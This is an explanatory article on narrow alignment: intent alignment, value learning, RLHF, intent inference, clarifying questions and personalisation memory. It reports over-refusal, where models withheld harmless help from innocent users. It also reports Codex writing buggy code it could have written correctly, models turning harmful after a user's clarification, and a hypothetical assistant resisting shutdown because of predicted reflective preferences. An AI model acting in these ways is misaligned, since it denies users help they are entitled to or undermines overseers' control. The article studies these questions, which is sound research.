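# Narrow alignment: AI systems that do what the user wants now, truthfully and without manipulation

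## What is narrow alignment?

Narrow alignment means that an AI system tries to do only what its user wants in the current question or task. It answers the question the user has in mind, truthfully and without manipulation, and does not act on a theory of what would be best for the user's life or for the world. The idea combines *intent alignment*, which concerns what a system is trying to do, with *narrow value learning*, which concerns how much of a person's wishes the system has to learn. Both are older ideas from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want.

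Suppose a shopper asks a shop's AI assistant which of two laptops is better for video editing. The assistant could answer her literal question by naming one, even if neither could run her editing software. Her *immediate intent* is what she wants from this request, including what she leaves unsaid but would confirm if asked. She wants a true answer that applies to the kind of editing she does, and she wants the assistant to mention it if the cheaper laptop would do just as well. She also has *long-term goals*, which run over months, years or a lifetime. She is saving for a house, and a new laptop sets that back. The shop has its own interest, because it may earn more on one laptop than on the other.

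When a user asks which laptop edits video better, a narrowly aligned assistant compares the processors, memory and screens, answers her question, and perhaps asks what sort of footage she works with. It does not lecture her about saving for a house deposit or push the laptop with the higher margin. The border between immediate intent and long-term goals is not sharp. If she adds that she is saving for a house and wants to spend as little as possible, a low price becomes part of her request, and an assistant that ignored it would fail her. But she has not asked for advice about the house if she never mentions it, however much she cares about it.

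The shop's interest raises a different difficulty, because the shop pays for the assistant and writes its instructions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what happens when one party acts on behalf of another. He argues that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Narrow alignment means alignment with the user, so an assistant that steers shoppers towards higher-margin products is not narrowly aligned, even if it serves the shop faithfully.

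### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, describes a spectrum between learning a person's near-term wishes and learning their distant ones in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end, a system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to pursue them without that person. It could carry on if the person died tomorrow, and could even rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. Such a system might choose radically different subgoals from the person's own on the scale of months and years, because it judges that they better achieve what the person really wants.

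In narrow value learning, a system learns the subgoals and working preferences a person is acting on now. Christiano's examples include scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone and fixing a particular bug without introducing new problems. The system may correct errors, but only those the person could recognise as errors. A narrow assistant might point out to the shopper that the laptop she favours has no slot for her camera's memory card, while an ambitious one might talk her out of buying any laptop, for the sake of the house.

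The narrow approach is appealing largely because the ambitious one is difficult. People are uncertain how to balance their own welfare against other people's, for example, and answer simple questions about it inconsistently. Christiano doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. An ambitious system would also have to extrapolate to population ethics and unforeseen technologies, and he found it unclear how anyone would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Where a person's preferences are inconsistent or undetermined, a narrow value learner need only do as well as a human would and make the kinds of improvement that people reliably regard as improvements. Christiano's reservation is that a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use that ability. He also argues, however,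 that the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears.

*Narrow value learning* has a second definition in the same literature, based on domain. On this definition, a system learns narrowly if it produces the behaviour people want within some range of situations, without being expected to cope with novel ones. The simplest case is imitation, in which the system copies a supervisor and so cannot outperform her. A system that learns from people's judgements of behaviour also counts, and it can outperform the supervisor because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves. The definition concerns only the system's observable behaviour, whether or not the system represents preferences internally. Domains vary in breadth, from learning what food somebody likes to learning that person's life goals and helping to achieve them. When the domain includes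 every possible situation, the result is close to ambitious value learning.

The definitions differ most clearly over life goals. Under the domain-based definition, a program that learned a person's life goals and advanced them capably would be a very general narrow learner. Christiano's definition depends on how distant the goals are, so it would place the same program towards the ambitious end. Imitation is a less clear case. A program that reproduced good salespeople's replies without understanding what any shopper wanted would qualify as narrow by domain. Read literally, Christiano's definition excludes it because it has learned nobody's subgoals, though arguably any imitation good enough to be useful would have to learn them. Narrow alignment uses "narrow" in Christiano's sense, so a general assistant that handles laptops, tax forms and French verbs can be narrowly aligned in all of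 them, provided it serves the request at hand.

### Trying and succeeding

The other half of the idea is intent alignment, which Christiano defined in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP as the property that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant can meet this definition and still make mistakes. Suppose it assumes the shopper makes long films and recommends the heavier, faster laptop, when she actually edits short clips on trains and would prefer the light one. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to recommend what she wanted. It could also be wrong about the laptops themselves. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An assistant built to push the laptop with the higher profit margin would not be aligned, even if it happened to recommend the right one.

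Trying to do what the user wants includes trying to find out what that is. When deciding whether to ask, an aligned assistant weighs its uncertainty and how much the choice matters to the user against the annoyance of another question, though it can misjudge this too.

Critics of the division between motive and competence object that it treats some hard problems as matters of competence, which can make them seem less urgent than they are. These problems include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. An assistant that repeats a manufacturer's false claims in good faith is intent-aligned, even if it leads a shopper to buy the wrong laptop.

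It is also not clear what "trying" means for a language model. It seems to be a mistake to infer what a model is trying to do from its training objective. Natural selection optimised humans for reproduction, but most people are not trying to have as many children as possible.

### A test for misalignment

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem when they examined Codex, a model that writes computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) acknowledges that it is unclear how far such models have intent, so it gives conditions for misalignment that experimenters can check. A model that produces B when its user would have preferred A is misaligned if it could have produced A and could distinguish requests that call for A from requests that call for B. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is merely incompetent. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary,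 so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

"Capable" includes hidden abilities. A model counts as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, editing the model's internals, or training it further on much less data than the original training used. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. This last test is hard to apply from outside, because an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can seldom be sure which skills a task requires.

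Codex learned to predict how code continues by training on public code, good and bad, from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The researchers reasoned that such a model is better described as trying to continue the prompt in the usual way than as trying to help, so it would continue confused code with more confused code. They checked this on 158 short programming problems with tests for correctness. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug for 30 of them, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Before each new problem they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly buggy. In some runs they added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. This gap was wider for larger models, and the instruction reduced it only a little.

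Here A is working code and B is buggy code. Codex wrote working code more often after correct examples, which is evidence that it could have output A. There is less evidence that it could tell what the user wanted. The researchers assumed that a little further training would easily teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered another explanation, that the buggy examples might have been so unlike the training data that the model could not write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the definition "has various problems and subtleties".

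One of these problems is that users weigh several qualities at once. A programmer wants code that works, but preferably also code that is short, clear and perhaps elegant. The shopper wants speed, but she also cares about weight, noise and price. Showing that a system could have done better on one quality doesn't show that it could have done better overall, or that it understood how the user would trade one quality against another. If the assistant recommends a heavy laptop for its speed, an experimenter can't count that as misalignment without knowing how much speed she would give up for a lighter one.

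In reply to this objection, the test's proponents granted that it carries an unstated "all else being equal". Ideally, A would be the answer the user judges best and B would be any worse answer. Specific categories such as "buggy code" are simpler to analyse, however, and the proponents argued in 2021 that the complication would rarely change the result for models of that time. This argument is persuasive for Codex, since a programmer gains nothing from a loop that stops too early, but less so for advice, where the best answer depends on a balance of priorities that the user may never have stated.

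### From predicting text to following instructions

Codex's habit comes from the way language models learn. In *pretraining*, a model processes a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nothing in this exercise rewards helping anybody. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question about laptops with three more questions about laptops, because web pages often run that way. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. (In the phrase "emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning", which belongs to a line of research that includes *Conditional misalignment* (2026), "narrow" describes the training data, such as a set of insecure computer code, and has nothing to do with whose goals a system serves.)

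The historical case of fine-tuning for intent is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, start from the observation that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and proceeded in three steps:

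1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model so that it earned higher scores.

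Training a system in this way to score well on a reward model is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other:

P(labeller prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))

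If two answers have equal scores, a labeller is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either. If one leads by a point, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the labellers' actual choices. In the third step, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's answers drifted far from those of its fine-tuned starting point, to keep it from over-optimising an imperfect score.

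Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Such a small amount of extra training probably brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had, so by the Codex test a good part of GPT-3's unhelpfulness was misalignment.

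InstructGPT learned the labellers' reading of what users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labellers to infer the intent behind each prompt and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and did not know where the answers would be used. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers also shaped the result through their labelling instructions. They assessed truthfulness rather than honesty because they could not compare the model's statements with its beliefs. OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied much of the data, did not always want what their own end users wanted. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

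### "Alignment" in current usage

Researchers now use "alignment" for several different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. InstructGPT falls into this category. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue goals contrary to human interests and escape human control.

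Narrow alignment is closest to Task Reliability, but the two differ in how they treat mistakes and in whose wishes count. Task Reliability counts any shortfall from the most competent possible output as misalignment, so the assistant that misjudged the shopper's films would be misaligned to that extent. Jha and colleagues also use the developer's intentions as the standard, rather than the user's. If the shop's developers want the assistant to push the higher-margin laptop and it does so skilfully, Task Reliability would count it as aligned.

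Jha and colleagues argue that the three aims can conflict. Getting a model to make up fewer facts serves Social Judiciousness, because the model then spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that this makes the system more capable without making it safer. They accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may serve both Takeover Avoidance and Social Judiciousness without making Task Reliability much worse, but they have found no published argument that the aims always agree. They give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online and can maximise clicks, as their designers intend, while feeding addiction or polarisation. Narrow alignment would prevent some of this harm, because few users want an addictive feed, but it would still allow polarisation among people who each got the articles they asked for.

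## How does a system work out what the user wants now?

People rarely spell out everything they want. A user who uploads a twelve-page report and writes "make this shorter" might want it cut to one page, or might want tighter sentences with every point kept. A narrowly aligned assistant has to infer which she means, and sometimes it should ask her.

### Words as evidence

The standard account of this inference comes from probability theory. An intent is likely if it is common among people in the user's position, and if someone who had it would express it in the user's words:

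P(intent | words) ∝ P(intent) × P(words | intent)

The *prior*, P(intent), is how probable the intent was before the user wrote anything. The *likelihood*, P(words | intent), is the chance that someone with that intent would use those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant multiplies the two numbers for each possible intent and scales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people who upload such a report want it cut to one page and 60% want it tightened. Of those who want one page, 35% would write "make this report shorter". Only 10% of the others would, since most of them would write something like "tighten this up". Multiplying gives 0.14 for one page and 0.06 for tightening, which scale to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A user who writes "make this report shorter" therefore probably wants one page, even though more people want tightening. Now suppose she adds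 that her board has five minutes to read the report, and that people who want one page are four times as likely to mention this. The odds of one page rise from 7:3 to 28:3, a probability of about 0.9.

Some systems explicitly calculate how likely it is that a user has particular preferences. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent books flights for a user whose preferences are weights on price, carrier and other features. The agent updates its probabilities for these weights after each request, aiming to choose well among new flights without further instructions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a similar task to assess language models. It compares them with an ideal assistant that revises its beliefs about the user after every round and recommends the best flight according to those beliefs. Such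 a comparison can distinguish a model that estimates the user's preferences poorly from one that estimates them well but still recommends the wrong flight.

### How language models do it implicitly

Nobody gives a chatbot a table of priors. It picks up something similar in pretraining, because the reply that follows a request usually depends on what the writer of the request wanted. A model that predicts replies well must therefore behave roughly as if it weighted each possible reply by the probability of the intent behind it:

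P(reply | words) = Σ P(intent | words) × P(reply | words, intent)

The sum runs over all possible intents, but the network doesn't have to contain a list of them or compute the sum term by term. If 70% of the replies to such requests in its training data were one-page summaries, a good predictor would write one about 70% of the time. RLHF then rewards the replies that people rate highly, which can push the model to act on the most popular reading of a request nearly every time, even when that reading is far from certain.

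Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes how far this implicit inference has come. Around 2015, as a robotics researcher, she worried that a robot told to clean up a room might find a beautifully built house of cards, and nothing in the instruction would tell it to leave the cards standing. By 2024, when she worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, its Gemini model could answer that the person probably cared about the house of cards. She was now more concerned with whether training makes a model act on such knowledge. Developers cannot yet just ask a model what people want and train it to do that, because a change of wording can reverse the answer. In her example, a model rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy when it had to explain its answer, but accepted the plan when it could only reply yes or no.

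### Assistance games

An *assistance game* explicitly models the system's uncertainty about what the user wants. Its two players, a human and an assistant, share a goal that only the human knows. Researchers also call this *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, because the assistant infers the goal from the human's behaviour.

At each step *t*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ and the assistant takes an action *a*ᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the current situation *s* and the hidden goal *θ*. The assistant tries to maximise the expected total:

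*J* = E[Σ *γ*^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)]

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The assistant cannot see *θ*, so it has to average over the goals that fit what the human has done so far. The human's actions are therefore evidence of the goal, as words were in the earlier example. Watching or asking can be worthwhile even if it achieves nothing else, because it improves the assistant's later choices.

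Earlier experiments used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested the idea in a version of the building game Minecraft, where the goal was to build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the human could see the blueprint. Each correctly placed or removed block earned a point, and each mistake lost one.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build little or nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network estimates which type of block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose among them.

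Laidlaw and colleagues first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated human. It built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved only four actions. In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house under several conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

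The assistant's success depended on its model of human behaviour, which serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Simulated humans who pursued the goal almost perfectly predicted real people poorly, since real people build more slowly and make mistakes. Assistants trained with these idealised humans also performed worst across the range of simulated partners. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players. An assistant that overestimates how carefully people choose their actions or words will infer too much from those choices.

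The Minecraft results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but weaker evidence about chatbots. The participants gave no spoken or written instructions, and the researchers compared AssistanceZero with imitation but not with full RLHF. They also sketched a version for language models, in which the moves are messages and the hidden goal is a task description. One model plays the user, and another judges whether the task was completed. The researchers expect this training to encourage clarifying questions, but they had not yet tried it.

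An assistance game can be narrow or ambitious, depending on what *θ* covers. In the Minecraft example, *θ* represents one house, but it could also represent everything a person wants from the next twenty years. An assistant that inferred and pursued all of that would be doing ambitious value learning. For narrow alignment, designers have to restrict *θ* to the task at hand.

### When to ask

Suppose the assistant has only the words "make this report shorter", so one page has a probability of 0.7 and tightening 0.3. A right guess is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one 2, since a badly shortened report still saves her a little work. A question costs her 1 in time and annoyance. If the assistant guesses one page, the expected value is:

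0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If the assistant asks and the user answers clearly, it then does the right thing, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9. Guessing is worth 2 + 8*p*, where *p* is the probability of the likelier intent, so the assistant should ask unless *p* is above 0.875. After the remark about the board's five minutes, *p* is about 0.9, so the assistant should cut the report to one page without asking.

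The threshold depends on the stakes. In general, guessing is better than asking when *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the value lost by asking and *L* is the difference in value between a right and a wrong guess. If the assistant can easily undo a wrong version, so that a wrong guess is worth 8, the threshold falls to 0.5. It should then cut the report to one page, say so, and offer the alternative. If a wrong guess would overwrite her only copy and is worth −30, the threshold rises to 0.975.

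The calculation also assumes that the answer will make clear what the user wants, but users may ignore a question or answer it vaguely. If the user gives a useful answer with probability *q*, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its best guess, asking is worth 6.6 + 2.4*q*. That is better than guessing only if *q* is above about 0.42.

A good question should also distinguish between the intents that are still plausible. In the example, "One page, or keep every point?" would settle what the user wants, whereas a question about fonts would leave the odds at 7:3. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) presents an algorithm that picks questions partly by estimating how much uncertainty each would remove. In a simplified shopping task with real products, it helped a language model make better choices while asking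 shoppers fewer questions.

### Do language models ask?

By default, language models seldom ask users what they mean. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested whether models could judge if questions were ambiguous, then had them answer the same questions. The models could often recognise the ambiguity but rarely asked for clarification when answering. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The failure is therefore partly that models don't act on uncertainty they can detect.

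In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of asking users too few or too many questions, using ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. For instance, "senior" employees might be the oldest, the highest-ranking or the longest-serving. The researchers decided in advance what a simulated user wanted, and the user revealed a preference only if the model asked about it or got it wrong. They did not tell the models that the requests were ambiguous.

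GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually tried to answer at once. Depending on the type of task, only 19% to 38% of their conversations were free of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a plain instruction to ask when it detected ambiguity. They also tried a more detailed prompt, which they had refined by reviewing 600 earlier conversations for mistakes. On the factual questions, the results were:

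| | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Average conversation length | 1.90 turns | 4.20 turns | 2.10 turns |
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Conversations without any of the three faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The plain instruction replaced wrong assumptions with badly chosen questions. It helped more on charts, where the share of faultless conversations rose from 19.9% to 29.6%. The refined prompt did best on all three types of task, but most conversations still contained a fault. Its advantage may be smaller outside these benchmarks, since the conversations used to refine it came from them.

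Training can change the habit more deeply than a prompt can. Ordinary RLHF scores one reply at a time, so a full answer based on a wrong assumption can score higher than a useful question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scored each reply by the conversation that followed. A second model played the user for a few more turns, and the score combined task success, a rating for interactivity and a penalty for length. When a user asked for code to split a text file into words, the original model also removed punctuation and common words without checking that the user wanted this. The retrained model asked about such choices first.

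The retrained model, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored on average 18.5% higher than the best baseline on writing, coding and mathematics tasks. Its absolute scores remained modest, with accuracy on mathematics rising from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The interactivity rating is a possible weakness, because a system could get a high rating by asking questions that engage users but don't help them.

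CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often on a separate set of questions about short passages. It asked about 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, compared with 95.6%. The values from the report example allow a rough comparison of the two models. In that example, failing to ask about an ambiguous request reduced the value by 1.4, from 9 to 7.6, and asking an unnecessary question reduced it by 1. With those values, and if every question were well chosen, CollabLLM's behaviour would be better for users than GPT-4o's only if more than about 31% of requests were ambiguous.

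### When intent emerges over several turns

Users often reveal what they want a piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete instructions into small pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts over several turns. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and summarising, and ran each case ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations.

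Laban and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored about 95% as well as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording was not the main problem. *Aptitude*, a model's score near the top of its ten runs, fell by 16%, while *unreliability*, the gap between its good and bad runs, rose by 112%. The models often filled gaps with assumptions, gave a complete answer too early, and then stuck with it as new facts arrived.

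Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the complete instructions at once and 59.1% when they came in pieces over several turns. Restating everything at each turn raised the score to 65.3%. A single restatement at the end raised it to 76.6%, but a real assistant cannot know which turn will be the last. These results weaken the case for guessing first and correcting later, since a wrong first guess may be harder to undo than assumed in the calculation.

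The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated users are unusual in that they reveal at most one fact per turn but always stay on the subject and eventually supply enough information. Laban and colleagues think the losses with real people are probably larger. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops but dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability, and report that a method designed to close the gap significantly reduces the loss. Models perform well when they receive all the information at once, which supports this view.

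An assistant sometimes assumes at first that the user means harm. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to imitate a celebrity's Instagram account. They listed the harmless pieces of information that would meet each user's real need and counted how many a model supplied. They tested 14 models in 5,970 simulated conversations.

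On the first turn, the models met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the user's need. When the same message stated the innocent purpose, they met between 25.1% and 72.1%, so they had often withheld information they could have given. When the user clarified her purpose later in the conversation, they met between 37.0% and 75.2%. Part of that recovery came from having more turns in which to supply information. GPT-5.4 went from 31.4% to 42.8% without clarification and to 65.4% with it.

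Explaining the purpose raised the usefulness of a reply by 16.4 percentage points above the model's average, while complaining about the refusal lowered it by 7.1 points. Bayes' rule suggests why an explanation should count for more. A fraudster and a student are about equally likely to protest that a refusal is unfair, but the student is more likely to describe a plausible assignment. Fraudsters can still invent assignments, though, and Zheng and colleagues included only users with innocent aims. An innocent explanation is evidence about what the user wants, but it doesn't make every answer harmless. After a clarification, some models gave harmful replies much more often. The share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

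### When the user is mistaken

So far, only the assistant has been unsure what the user wants, but the user may also be wrong about what her own report contains. Suppose she tells the assistant to delete section 4 because she thinks it repeats section 2, but section 4 contains the only copy of the budget her board has to approve.

Her *preferences as elicited* are what she says or chooses when asked now, which is to delete the section. Her *preferences on reflection* are what she would want done now after long and well-informed thought, which is to keep the budget. Both concern the same edit this afternoon. Christiano has clarified that he means preferences on reflection when he writes of serving people's "short-term preferences". He uses "short-term" to describe what the preference is about, not how much thought went into it. A chess player's first instinct and her choice after an hour's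 analysis are both preferences about the next move.

Christiano's reason is that some things people want from an assistant make little sense as elicited preferences. For example, a user may want to stay in control and be well informed, but she cannot always tell whether she is. An assistant that relied only on what she said could leave her misinformed while she reported that all was well.

Critics object that a user may disagree with her reflective self about a great deal, so an assistant that serves her reflective self may displease her. The problem is most serious when she tries to switch the assistant off. If it predicted, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running, it would have a reason to resist. Christiano accepts that designers may want to guarantee human control even where people would not prefer it on reflection. He also grants that no particular process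 of reflection is certain to reveal what someone actually wants.

When the user is plainly mistaken, a narrow system should tell her about the mistake and then do what she asks once she knows. In this case, it should point out that section 4 contains the only budget and ask whether she still wants to delete it. The system can use what she would want on reflection to decide what to mention, but not to overrule her. This fits the definition of immediate intent, which includes what she would confirm if asked. She can check a fact about her report far more easily than a prediction about what she would think after a month of reflection. Long reflection would also involve her career, her finances and her other aims, and a system that acted on its own conclusions about those would no longer be narrow.

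The assistant does not need to stop for every slip. If the user types "section 44" in a report with six sections, and the context makes clear that she means section 4, the assistant can proceed and tell her about the correction. If it cannot reach her before a deadline, it should choose the option that is easiest to reverse, such as moving the section to a separate file. But if she reads the assistant's warning and replies that the board already has the budget, it should delete section 4.

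## Why does it not understand the user's long-term goals?

The user who wants her report shortened also has plans she hasn't mentioned. She may be hoping for a promotion, or she may want to finish the report so she can change careers. An assistant can serve her well now without knowing which. The complaint that it "doesn't understand" her long-term goals could mean that it lacks information about them, that it cannot infer them from her behaviour, or that its developers did not build it to pursue them.

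Assistants in 2026 know more about their users than they used to, because many of them keep memories between conversations. They can also often describe what someone in the user's position probably wants from the next ten years. Behaviour alone never determines what a person values, but people infer one another's goals all the time by adding assumptions, and language models seem to do the same.

The claim that the assistant doesn't pursue the user's long-term goals holds up best. Developers mostly train assistants on people's judgements of individual replies, so even an assistant that could describe those goals correctly would have had little training in advancing them. Dragan worries about this gap between what a system knows and what it is trained to do. The gap is partly deliberate in a narrow assistant, because a system that pursued the user's long-term goals on its own account would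 be an ambitious value learner.

### What memory adds

A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. As *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains, a goal the user mentioned last week is lost unless something adds it to the model's input again. Products now do this automatically. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support memory across conversations, and leaked system prompts suggest they usually insert a fixed set of notes about the user at the start of each new conversation.

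These notes can record a goal the user has stated, but much of the evidence about her goals is elsewhere. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes this evidence as scattered across chats, social media, calendars and locations, and often implicit, changing or private. For example, a calendar full of evening classes might reveal more about her career plans than a year of requests to edit reports.

Models can infer some of what a user leaves unstated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that they could generally uncover a simulated user's unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varied widely between tasks. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) set a harder test. It gave models a person's plan and an incomplete list of her goals, and required them to name all her goals. None of the models asked a question, and their accuracy varied. Both tests used limited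 tasks with a known answer, which a person's hopes for the next decade seldom have.

Real conversations are harder to interpret than simulated ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting facts about users from their past conversations and asked human annotators to check them. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations came from real people. The most common fault was overgeneralisation, at 53.9% of the doubtful cases. For example, the model might infer that a user "is learning French" because she once asked for a translation. It also mistook the content of a task for information about the user, and in one case recorded five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

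Mistakes like these can be reduced. In a small trial with 250 extracted facts, a second model flagged the unsupported ones and the first model revised them, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90%. Models also had trouble knowing when to use a fact. They judged 20% to 40% more facts relevant to a new request than people did, and in 54.6% of cases people thought the personalised reply was no better than a generic one. Most of the study concerns minor facts, such as whether a user writes Java or likes bullet points. If models overinterpret evidence about these, they will probably do worse with life goals, for which there is less evidence.

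An assistant that knows a user's long-term goal may still not keep to it. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) wrote 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. One model argued for the goal while another, playing the user, pushed back for ten rounds. Over the rounds, the first model increasingly sided with the immediate preference. A description of the user's personality made no significant difference, but the model gave way significantly more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience.

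The model had argued for the goal at the outset, so ignorance of the goal cannot explain the change. The change may not have been a failure, because the researchers had told the model that it could reconsider, and a narrow assistant should eventually accept an informed user's decision. They measured only whether each reply supported the goal, so their results could not distinguish a model that wrote "this is risky, but it's your choice" from one that began to call the workouts safe.

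Personal details can also make a model more independent. When Kelley and Riedl gave nine models personal questions from Reddit, the models were more likely to challenge the user's view of her problem if they also had a description of her. But these descriptions were random combinations of traits rather than real histories, so the result shows more about how models react to personal information than about how well they understand a person.

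### Why behaviour fits many goals

Suppose the assistant had a perfect record of everything the user does. It sees that she orders a takeaway every evening. Several accounts of her goals would explain this equally well:

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | She picks the option that serves her goal best | Orders a takeaway |
| Saving money | She gives in to temptation when she is tired | Orders a takeaway |
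| Saving money | She underestimates what takeaways cost | Orders a takeaway |
| Neither | She follows a habit | Orders a takeaway |
| Cooking at home | She always picks the option that serves her goal worst | Orders a takeaway |

The last row is absurd, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They describe a person with two components. A *reward function*, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how well it serves her goals. A *planner*, *p*, turns those goals into a *policy*, *π*, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result:

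*p*(*R*) = *π*

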